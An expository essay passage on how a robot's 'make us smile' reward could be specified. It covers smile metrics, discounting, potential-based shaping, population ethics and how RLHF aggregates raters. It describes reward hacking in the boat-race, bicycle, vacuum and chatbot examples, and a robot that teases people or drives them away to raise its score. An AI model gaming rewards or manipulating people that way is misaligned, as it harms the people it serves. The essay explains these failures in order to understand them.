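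If the programmer combines the four measures in a weighted sum with positive weights, the conversation still can't score highest. A robot could pick its policy at random every evening, with a 65 per cent chance of the big laugh, 30 per cent of the grin and 5 per cent of teasing. Over many evenings it would average 3.95 smiles, 186 seconds of smiling, a peak of 0.725 and a summed intensity of 40. All four averages are higher than the conversation's figures, so the random robot scores more on average than the conversation does, whatever the weights. At least one of its three policies must therefore score more too.

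The robot receives a reward at every step, so the programmer also has to divide each total into per-step rewards. This is easy for duration, where the reward is 1 for every second of smiling, and for summed intensity, where it is $x_t$. To reward the count, the program has to store whether the person was smiling a second ago. To reward the peak, it has to store the session's highest intensity so far and reward only increases over it. A robot that gets a laugh of 1.0 in the first five seconds then has no reason to do anything for the other 595, because no later smile can exceed that intensity.

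### Thresholds and scales

The programmer might try to favor the conversation by ignoring faint smiles. If the detector treats every intensity below 0.5 as no smile, the teasing and the grin both score zero. The conversation then scores highest on duration, with 60 seconds compared with five for the laugh, and also on count and summed intensity.

This works only while the robot can't strengthen the grin. If the robot raises it from 0.2 to 0.51, say by asking for a bigger smile for the photograph, the grin counts for 600 seconds again and has a summed intensity of 306. The threshold also gives the robot a precise target, because the duration measure rewards a smile of 0.51 as much as a smile of 1.0.

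The count is sensitive to a different setting, the minimum gap between separate smiles. Real smiles waver, and a smile that hovers around 0.5 would register as a new smile each time it rose above the threshold. A programmer would normally deal with this by merging smiles that come close together. Suppose the teasing produces a one-second smile every ten seconds, with nine-second gaps. If the program merges smiles separated by less than ten seconds, the 60 smiles become a single smile lasting 591 seconds. For the same evening, teasing goes from the highest count to the joint lowest, and its duration increases nearly tenfold.

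Summing intensity assumes that the detector's scale is meaningful, so that a second at 0.6 is worth three seconds at 0.2. But a detector may have been trained only on people's judgements of which of two smiles is broader, and any scale that keeps the smiles in the same order fits those judgements equally well. Cubing every intensity, for instance, preserves the order, but the conversation then has the highest summed intensity, at about 13, compared with 5 for the laugh, 4.8 for the grin and 1.6 for the teasing.

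Choosing between the two scales takes a further judgement about how people trade the breadth of a smile against its duration. *Back to Bentham?* (1997), by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, presents a theory of this kind for pleasure and pain. In the theory, the value of an episode is the sum of the values of its moments, but only on a scale calibrated against duration. The programmer could ask the family how many seconds of a faint smile, with intensity 0.2, are as good as one second of a broad smile, with intensity 0.6. The original scale is right if they say three, and the cubed scale is right if they say 27. Few families have an answer ready, and they might not give the same one twice.

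### When the smiles come

All the figures so far count a smile at the end of the session as much as one at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, they don't. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for every one of the 600 seconds, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{599} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{600}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 99.8$$

So 600 rewarded seconds give a return of about 99.8, and half of that comes from the first 69 seconds. Another year of smiling would raise the return only to 100.

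Discounting can change which policy scores higher. It reduces the fixed grin's summed intensity from 120 to about 20. The conversation's total depends on when the smiles occur. If its three smiles begin at 0, 200 and 400 seconds, the total is about 12.6, still below the grin's. If all three come in the first minute with barely a pause between them, the total is about 27, which is above the grin's. Discounting would therefore reward the robot for using up its best material at once, even though the person smiles for the same 60 seconds either way.

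### Counting the same thing twice

The count is also ambiguous in a way that the linguist Manfred Krifka analysed in a 1990 paper on the sentence "Four thousand ships passed through the lock last year." The number can refer to objects (four thousand different ships) or to events (four thousand passages, which a few hundred ships could have made by going back and forth).

"Sixty guests smiled this month" has the same two readings. A program that adds up onsets counts events, so one guest who smiles 60 times earns the robot as much as 60 guests who smile once each. To count guests instead, the program would have to recognise each face and keep a list. A second smile from the same person would then earn no reward, which would hardly suit a household of six living with the robot.

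Counting events can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the standard example. If a vacuum-cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it collects, it can score highly by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig recommend rewarding a clean floor instead, for example with one point per clean square at each time step. This replaces a count with a duration, so dumping dirt lowers the score. For smiles, though, the same change replaces an incentive to tease people with an incentive to produce a fixed grin.

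Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into a version of the problem by accident. They were training a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained program almost never reaches the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the half of each circle that brought it nearer and losing nothing on the other half.

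OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a motorboat racing game that most people understand to be about finishing the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI says that score is impossible to reach by completing the course in the normal way.

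Smiles are more like the targets in the boat race than the vacuum cleaner's dirt, because they fade on their own. The game puts the targets back while the agent waits, but the vacuum cleaner has to put the dirt back itself. A robot that earns reward per onset could wait for one smile to end before causing the next. It can earn more by cutting smiles short, perhaps by following every joke with an unpleasant remark, because a 20-second smile earns the same reward as a one-second smile and delays the next by 19 more seconds.

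Repetition isn't always a fault. A comedian who makes an audience laugh 60 times in an hour has done what the audience paid for. The bicycle's circling is a fault because riding towards the goal was valuable only as a way of reaching it. Rewards for this kind of progress can be fixed completely.

### Why a potential removes the gain from circling

Extra reward that guides a learner towards a goal is known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, a function $\Phi$ (phi) that gives a number to every state. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

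$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With $\gamma$ at 1, the rider gains 10 for moving ten metres closer to the goal and loses 10 for moving ten metres away, so riding in a circle back to the starting point earns a total of zero.

The general argument is short. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over $n$ steps, starting in state $s_0$:

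$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel because each state's potential is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over the whole future. That total depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore receives the same amount, and shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

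When $\gamma$ is below 1, a single lap can still look worthwhile. Suppose the bicycle is 100 metres from the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.99 per step, and a circle takes ten steps. By the formula, the lap earns $(0.99^{10} - 1) \times (-100)$, or about 9.6. But it also delays the remaining shaping rewards by ten steps, which reduces their value from 100 to about 90.4. The two amounts add up to exactly 100, so the lap adds nothing to the total shaping reward. It also delays the reward for reaching the goal by ten steps, so circling lowers the total reward.

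Many tasks end, and if an episode stops at step $n$, the term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ remains. The designer has to give every final state a potential of zero, including those where the bicycle falls over. Otherwise the agent may gain from ending the episode in one state instead of another.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that don't have this form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change without this form, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing, for a given task, all the changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

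The same repair doesn't work for the robot that teases, because it removes the gain from cycles, which in this case was the entire reward. The programmer could add 1 when a smile starts and subtract 1 when it ends, which amounts to using the number of people smiling as the potential. Every smile that starts either ends during the session or is still there at the finish, where the potential is zero by design, so the 1 added for it is always subtracted again. Teasing then earns a total reward of zero, but so does the conversation, the laugh, or anything else the robot could do.

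Shaping therefore requires a separate reward for what people really want. The bicycle rider gets one for arriving, but the motorboat got none for finishing the race. Its designers could have rewarded finishing and used progress along the course as a potential. Adding a potential to the game's own score would have left the lagoon as attractive as before, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward function stays the best. If that function counts smile onsets, teasing remains the best policy even with shaping.

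### Counting "ha"

Natasha Jaques, who led the sketching study, later worked on a reward that counts laughs. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and stored 14,232 of their exchanges with users. They then trained new bots on the stored exchanges, using rewards computed from what users had typed. One reward was the number of times the string "ha" occurred in a user's reply. The researchers chose it because psychologists have found that laughter builds solidarity.

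Counting occurrences of "ha" also measures something like duration or intensity. A user who types "hahaha" contributes three occurrences, as many as three users who each type "ha" once. If the program matched the two letters wherever they appeared, it would also have counted the "ha" in "what", "that" and "thanks". In one sample conversation, a user replies "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!", which contains "ha" twice but isn't laughter. It is unclear from the researchers' description whether the program made this mistake, but it is easy to make and would reward a bot for being thanked.

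The bot trained only on this reward became the most supportive and cheerful of all the bots. Jaques and colleagues measured the change by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "it will get better" in the bot's messages. They had noticed a similar shift in all the bots trained on users' reactions, and suggested that friendly language had drawn the positive reactions in the stored conversations.

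Ninety people recruited online then talked to the bots and rated them on seven-point scales. The laughter bot scored 3.20 for empathy, almost level with the best bot, but only 1.96 for quality. The bot trained to draw positive sentiment from users, as judged by a program that predicts emojis, scored 2.47 for quality. The laughter bot also scored lowest of the eight for relevance to what the user had said, and had the worst balance of upvotes and downvotes. The margins of error overlap, so the exact ranking may not mean much. Laughter was very rare, and it is unclear whether training on it produced more of it. The researchers thought they had too few stored conversations to teach some of the bots how to get the reactions they were rewarded for.

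The supportive bot was an unintended but fairly pleasant result. Another bot in the same experiment turned out worse. Part of its reward gave half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark, because asking questions is part of listening well. This bot asked a question in every message and filled each message to the maximum of 30 words and punctuation marks, with lines such as "where did you say to me?". The researchers had expected this reward to be easy to exploit, because the bot could earn it without any help from the user. The bots that were also penalised in training for straying from an ordinary chatbot's language, including the laughter bot, produced more realistic language.

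A larger experiment the next year shows more clearly what happens when the reward does go up. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, began with 45,179 usable exchanges and added "lol" to the strings that counted as laughter. This time they first checked which measures went with users' upvotes, and laughter did. The bots trained on a combination of eight such measures drew more laughter and more positive sentiment from new users than the original chatbot had. But the new users rated them lower:

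| Bot | Diversity | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 4.05 | 16.03 |
| Trained on eight measures, first version | 2.65 | 12.18 |
| Trained on eight measures, second version | 2.30 | 11.30 |
| Trained on laughter alone | 3.05 | 14.28 |
| Trained to avoid repetition | 2.95 | 15.48 |

The biggest difference was in diversity, with the trained bots repeating themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with limited data, the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards before. If so, they behaved much like the teasing robot, since a count goes up by the same amount whether or not the user has already heard the line. Two of the eight measures penalised repetition, but evidently not enough to prevent this.

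In the stored conversations, laughter went with upvotes, so it was a reasonable sign that users liked a message. But this correlation came from the messages the original chatbots happened to produce, and it did not guarantee that laughter would be as good a sign for a new bot whose messages were chosen to get laughter.

### What rose by a factor of 1.6

In July 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon began installing a smile-detecting terminal in about 240 shops to train its staff. English-language reports translate the terminal's name as "Mr Smile". An employee greets the terminal, which analyses more than 450 points on the face and the volume, clarity and pitch of the voice, then gives a score out of 100. Employees earn experience points and move up levels, as in a video game. Aeon had already tried the terminal in eight shops with about 3,400 staff and reported a 1.6-fold improvement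 after three months.

News reports differ on what had improved. Lu, in *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones*, wrote that "service attitude" had improved by up to 1.6 times. Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* identifies the figure as the rate at which employees greeted customers with a smile, though a reader of Lu's article could easily take it to mean that smile scores had gone from 50 to 80. According to IoTBiz's article on Aeon's smile-training terminal, Aeon measured the improvement by sending undercover visitors to the trial shops for three months to record whether staff smiled and greeted them.

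The 1.6 refers to how often employees greeted customers, while the terminal's score out of 100 measures how well they did it. An employee could go from greeting half of customers to greeting four in five without smiling any differently. Another could raise a practice score from 50 to 80 and still ignore most customers. The undercover survey was a sensible choice because Aeon was worried that staff had been greeting customers much less often since the pandemic, and because employees couldn't perform for the undercover visitors as they could for the terminal.

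The ratio also means little without the starting rate. That was at most 62.5 per cent, because a rate can't exceed 100 per cent, but the rise could have been from 60 to 96 per cent or from 5 to 8. The comparison was with the same company's shops before the trial, so other changes, including managers paying more attention to greetings, could have caused some of the rise.

The 1.6-fold increase does not measure customers' or employees' satisfaction. Some people objected that the scheme would make staff less happy. In the version of Lu's article in The Star, one person called a compulsory standard smile another form of customer harassment, a serious problem for Japanese shop workers, and another said that smiles should be "heartfelt". A greeting rate can rise while the smiles become less heartfelt, because it counts forced and spontaneous smiles alike. If a household read "smiling up 1.6 times"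 in its robot's monthly summary, it would not know whether that meant more smiles, longer ones or broader ones.

### Moments and memories

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted a way to add up pleasures so that lawmakers could compare the effects of their laws. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed seven things that affect the value of a pleasure: intensity, duration, certainty, how soon it comes, fecundity (the chance that more pleasure will follow), purity (the chance that pain will not follow), and extent (the number of people who share it).

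Most items on Bentham's list have a counterpart in a reward function. Intensity and duration together give the summed intensity. The expected return accounts for certainty, and the discount factor accounts for how soon a pleasure comes. Extent depends on who "us" is. The list does not include a count of separate pleasures, which suggests that Bentham would have valued 60 one-second smiles about the same as a single 60-second smile of the same intensity.

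Fecundity and purity explain part of what is wrong with the teasing. Sixty small smiles may well leave someone irritated for the rest of the evening, but that irritation isn't measured if the session ends after 600 seconds. To account for it, the programmer would have to keep measuring after the session and use a discount factor close enough to 1 for the irritation to matter. A better formula for combining the intensities wouldn't help.

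Bentham's method adds up moments, but people don't seem to remember experiences that way. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues asked people to put a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the same people kept a hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while the water became slightly warmer, though still unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation, known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people also gave little weight to duration when judging short films, including pleasant ones.

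The rule isn't universal. Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008) found that it didn't predict students' memories of a week's holiday especially well. But a ten-minute session is closer in length to a short film than to a holiday, so the rule may still apply.

A programmer could build the rule into the reward by setting the reward to the average of the peak and final intensity. The fixed grin would then score 0.2, and the conversation would score 0.6 if it ended on a smile. The big laugh would score 0.5 if it came early and the session ended in silence, but 1.0 if it came in the last five seconds, so the best plan would be to stay silent for 595 seconds and then tell the joke.

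By Bentham's sum, this evening is the worst in the table, with a summed intensity of 5. Whether it was a bad evening depends on whether the people who said "make us smile" wanted to enjoy the time or to remember it fondly. They may want both, and they usually don't have to choose. A robot that learns its reward from ratings they give the next morning would learn from their memories and leave out how they felt during the evening, even if nobody intended that.

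## Who "us" refers to and how its members are combined

A programmer who wants to reward smiles from several people has to decide which people count and how to combine their scores into one number. If the robot learns from ratings that people give the next morning, for example, someone has to decide who does the rating. Most households would ask whoever was in the room, which leaves out the child who went to bed early to get away from the noise. The robot may be able to influence which people count, and how it does so depends on how the programmer combines the scores.

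### A word that depends on the speaker

"Us" is an indexical, a word whose reference can shift from one context to another. "I" refers to Mary when Mary says it and to John when John says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that many philosophers think such words have two sorts of meaning. One is a fixed rule that every competent speaker knows, such as "'I' refers to whoever is speaking". The other is what the rule picks out on a particular occasion. "Us" has a single meaning, roughly "the speaker and some others", so it isn't ambiguous like "bank", but it leaves the instruction underspecified because that meaning doesn't settle who the others are.

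The philosopher John Perry distinguishes automatic indexicals, such as "tomorrow", which refers to the day after the speaker says it whatever the speaker intends, from discretionary ones, such as "that", whose reference depends on what the speaker has in mind. "Us" seems to be a mixture, because the speaker always belongs to the group but the other members depend on the speaker's intentions. A robot with a microphone and a clock could work out who "I" refers to and which day "tomorrow" is, but not who "us" refers to.

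Many languages, such as Quechua, have both an inclusive "we" (you and I, perhaps with others) and an exclusive "we" (I and others, but not you). English uses the same word for both. A prisoner who says "let us go" to a guard means the exclusive "us", while someone who says "let's go" to a friend means the inclusive one. "Make us smile" is normally exclusive, because the speaker is addressing the robot and doesn't care whether it smiles. On the inclusive reading, a robot with a face on a screen could meet part of the goal by displaying a smile.

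Ruling out the robot still leaves several candidates for "us":

- The programmers. They put the instruction into the code, so in one sense they are the speakers.
- The users. This group grows with every sale, and what amuses one household may keep the next one awake.
- Everyone alive now. That is about eight billion people, of whom the robot's camera sees a handful.
- Everyone who will ever live. Most of these people don't exist yet, and a powerful machine's actions could affect which of them ever do.

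### Each of us, most of us, or us on average

Suppose the programmer decides that "us" means the five people at home this evening. The sentence still doesn't specify whether the robot should make each of them smile, most of them, or all of them on average. The table shows three plans for the evening, with the number of minutes each person would spend smiling. The highest figure in each of the last three columns is in bold.

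| Plan | Minutes of smiling | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variety show | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | **6** | 6 | 2 |
| In-jokes that three people understand | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 | 5.4 | **9** | 0 |
| A short turn with each person | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

"Us on average" corresponds to the mean, which favours the variety show. "Most of us" could correspond to the median (the middle person's figure), which favours the in-jokes because three of the five people smile for nine minutes. "Each of us" corresponds to the minimum, which favours giving everyone a turn.

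The mean, median and minimum are all reasonable readings, but each has a drawback. The mean lets one person's long laugh make up for another's dull evening. With the in-jokes, the median stays at 9 whatever happens to the two people who don't understand them. The minimum depends only on the gloomiest person, so more laughter from the other four adds nothing to the reward.

The mean and the minimum also assume that a minute of smiling is worth the same from everyone, though some people smile more readily than others. Suppose two people enjoy every joke equally, but the first smiles for 30 seconds at each one and the second for 10. A robot that maximises the mean will tell all its jokes to the first person, while one that maximises the minimum will tell three-quarters of them to the second.

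### When the agent can change the group

A programmer can fix who counts as "us" when someone gives the instruction, or let the group change later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between "I" and "the person who invented bifocals". When Mary says "I", the word refers to Mary in every situation she describes, while "the person who invented bifocals" refers to whoever invented them in that situation, which could be someone else. For the robot, "us" could likewise be a list of names or a description such as "whoever is in the room". The three-line reward function uses a description, because `find_faces` runs again on every frame.

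If "us" is defined by a description, the robot can earn reward by changing who fits it. The next table starts with the five people watching the variety show, on the assumption that each person smiles just as much when others come or go.

| Who is in the room | Total | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyone except the person at 2 minutes | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| All five and ten visitors at 1 minute each | 40 | 2.7 | 1 |
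| Only the person at 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the total would invite the ten visitors. One that maximises the mean or the minimum would get rid of people until only the person who smiles most was left. This could be as simple as playing music that someone dislikes. If the person at 2 minutes is the grandfather, he will probably go to his room. Hibbard warned that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, which is the same incentive in a more powerful machine.

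A newcomer to the group raises the total by smiling at all, raises the mean only by smiling more than the current mean, and can never raise the minimum. Tests with the same five people every evening would not reveal the difference between the total and the mean, because the total would always be five times the mean and both would rank every plan in the same order.

### Total and average views in population ethics

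Philosophers have debated this choice in population ethics, which concerns actions that affect who exists and how many people there are. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, sets out the main positions. On the total view, the value of an outcome is $N \times Q$, where $N$ is the number of people and $Q$ is their average well-being. On the average view, it is $Q$. Utilitarians agree that the sum of well-being is what matters when the number of people is fixed, but they disagree about what matters when it can change.

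Derek Parfit raised the best-known objection to the total view in 1984. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2013) quotes his version, which starts from a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living". In the household version, only 1,801 visitors who each smiled for one second would be needed to beat the original five's total of thirty minutes (1,800 seconds).

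Some philosophers accept Parfit's conclusion, arguing that people are bad at imagining very large numbers and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. The second argument doesn't work for the smile total. On the total view, adding a miserable person makes things worse because well-being can be negative. Smiling time can't be negative, so a visitor who smiles for one second and is miserable for the rest of the evening still raises the robot's total.

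One difficulty with the average view is the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. Suppose the five people's figures measure well-being instead of smiling. Adding one person at −1 lowers the mean from 6 to about 4.8, while adding ten people at 4 lowers it to about 4.7. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the one person with a bad life than the ten with good lives.

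A critical-level theory adds a threshold $\alpha$ (alpha) and values an outcome at $N \times (Q - \alpha)$, so adding a person raises the value only if that person is above the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 1.5 minutes of smiling, the five people score 22.5. Removing the grandfather lowers the score to 22, and inviting the ten visitors lowers it to 17.5, so the robot has no reason to do either. But if the grandfather smiles for only one minute the next evening, the score is 21.5 with him and 22 without him, so the robot has a reason to remove him, as it would anyone below the threshold.

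Parfit's mere addition paradox makes it doubtful that a cleverer formula would avoid all these results. Adding five people at 6 to a population of five at 10, without affecting the first five, does not seem to make things worse. Ten people all at 8.5 would have a higher total, a higher mean and no inequality compared with that mixed population, so this seems better. It follows that ten people at 8.5 are better than five at 10, and repeating the steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. The argument does not assume the total view. *Population Ethics* also reports several proofs that no theory can satisfy every principle that people find compelling.

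A household can use its robot without solving population ethics. It could simply try to stop the robot from increasing its reward by changing who is in the group.

### A fixed list of names

The programmer could store the names of the five people, count any of them who is absent as zero, ignore everyone else, and always divide the total by five. Removing the grandfather would then lower the mean from 6 to 5.6 and the minimum from 2 to 0. Inviting the ten visitors would not change any of the scores. The total and the mean would again rank all plans in the same order, although the minimum could still rank them differently.

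This resembles the person-affecting views in population ethics, which Jan Narveson summed up as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. It removes the incentives in the table but creates others.

Counting an absent person as zero gives the robot a reason to keep people at home. If a daughter leaves for university, the robot loses her smiles every evening for years, so it gains by talking her out of going. The programmer could instead give the robot credit for her usual smiles while she is away. But then the robot gains by getting people to leave on evenings when they seem likely to smile less than usual. Averaging only over the listed people who are present would bring back the original problem.

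People who aren't on the list don't affect the reward, so the robot has no reason to avoid jokes that mock a dinner guest. A baby born next year wouldn't count until someone added the baby's name, and a robot that could influence who gets added could again change the group. The list also doesn't stop the robot from altering the people on it so that they smile more easily, which is the fault Hibbard found in his own proposal.

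A fixed list works less well for larger groups. A list of everyone alive now would be out of date within a second, and a machine that followed it would give no weight to anyone born later. It would treat the creation of a billion miserable people as neutral, as long as nobody on the list minded. Nobody could write a list of everyone who will ever live, partly because the machine's own actions would help determine who belonged on it. A fixed list is therefore reasonable for a household robot that can't do much harm outside the household, but poor for a machine that affects the whole world.

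### Raters as "us"

Companies that train chatbots rarely write down whose wishes count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A reward model, a function learned from these choices, gives higher scores to the sort of response people chose, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well. In effect, "us" means the people who made the comparisons, regardless of who uses the chatbot.

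In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, on topics from abortion to automation, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely these probabilities matched people's answers. If everyone chose the first of four ordered answers, a model that always chose the second would score 0.67, and one that always chose the fourth would score 0.

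Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Human feedback did not bring OpenAI's models closer to the public. The table compares davinci, which had learned only from internet text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

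| Income of the survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained on feedback was further than davinci from both the richer and the poorer group. It was closer to the richer group, while davinci was closer to the poorer one. OpenAI's models trained on feedback also tended to match liberal and well-educated people best. This fits OpenAI's report that the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier model, were mostly young people with college degrees. Almost none of those raters were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. But OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues could not show that the raters caused the difference.

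The differences between income groups are small compared with the overall drop, which occurred because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single answer on most questions. Real groups are divided, even on questions where most members agree. The model's answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, as if "us" meant only "most of us". Instructing the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little but did not remove the differences between groups.

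All nine models are now obsolete, and the questions covered only American opinion, so the scores don't apply to current chatbots. Developers can also recruit more widely. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. A wider pool of raters changes who is included but also produces more disagreement for the reward model to combine.

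### How a reward model merges disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how one reward model learns from people who disagree. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

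The household could use such a reward model to choose between charades, a film and a quiz. Three of the five people like charades best, then the film, then the quiz. The other two like the film best, then the quiz, then charades. Charades beats both the film and the quiz by three to two, so it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The film wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with charades and 100 per cent of those with the quiz, an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore gives the film the highest score, although a majority prefers charades to either alternative.

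| Activity | Borda count with honest answers | After the three charades fans misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Charades | 60% | **60%** |
| Film | **70%** | 40% |
| Quiz | 20% | 50% |

The last column shows what happens if the three people who want charades pretend to prefer the quiz to the film. The film loses their votes against the quiz, so charades comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters for a real chatbot would have the same incentive to misreport. Charades would also have won with honest answers if nobody had suggested the quiz, so the result depends on which options the designer includes.

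Merging can also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose they make up 80 per cent of users and each loses 0.05 units of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20 per cent each gain 1 unit. Including the information gives an average gain of 0.16 units. But if everyone chooses the response they prefer, 80 per cent of comparisons favour the response without the information, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

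The reward model ranks options by average benefit when people's disagreements behave like random noise of the same kind for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can do this in every case from people's comparisons of options alone. They also note that giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement, because it could let a small group with extreme preferences determine the result.

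### Strength of feeling

People don't always choose the response they slightly prefer, and this turns out to help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a person's choices become more random as the options become closer in value. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility for each option, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With $\beta$ at 5, the well-off students in the Pell Grant example are nearly indifferent and favour the grant information in about 44 per cent of their choices, while the low-income students favour it in more than 99 per cent. About 55 per cent of all comparisons then favour including the information, which is also the better option by average benefit. If each well-off student loses 0.15 instead of 0.05,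 the share drops to about 46 per cent, even though including the information still has the higher average benefit. The comparisons therefore contain some evidence of how strongly people feel, but not enough to guarantee that the option favoured in most of them has the highest average benefit.

To measure how much a method can lose in this way, Gölz and colleagues define its distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$. When $\beta$ is 5, that bound is about 2.5, so in some populations even the best method would achieve only about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility.

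For large $\beta$, the distortion of RLHF is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount. When developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, as in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no upper limit under some ways of choosing which responses to compare. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the distortion at about $\beta/2$ in all these settings. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the household example, it would choose charades.

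These are worst cases for a mathematical model, not measurements of how dissatisfied real users are. Researchers have also continued to reassess RLHF. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposal for handling misreporting that takes the median of estimates fitted to different raters, so that one person's exaggeration has little effect.

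### Keeping the disagreement visible

A reward model can also record that people disagree about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, described by a mean and a variance or by a set of probabilities. They tested the models on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, which had asked some raters to choose the more helpful response and others to choose the less harmful one. The models' input did not include which instruction the raters had received.

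The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the response itself explained. In the version with a mean and a variance, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 0.53 for the two together. The drop showed that the merged data contained a disagreement that the responses couldn't explain.

The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. This fell to 13.4 per cent when they used the version based on a set of probabilities and ranked answers by the low end of each range of scores. Accuracy at choosing the more helpful response to harmless prompts fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Using the low end is close to the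 minimum rule, since an answer scores well only if it is acceptable under both instructions. But the experiment combined just two instructions, each with a clear purpose, and disagreements among thousands of raters may not separate into such clear groups.

Comparisons alone also don't determine how wide the ranges should be. In the version with a mean and a variance, the predicted chance that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ depends on

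$$\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

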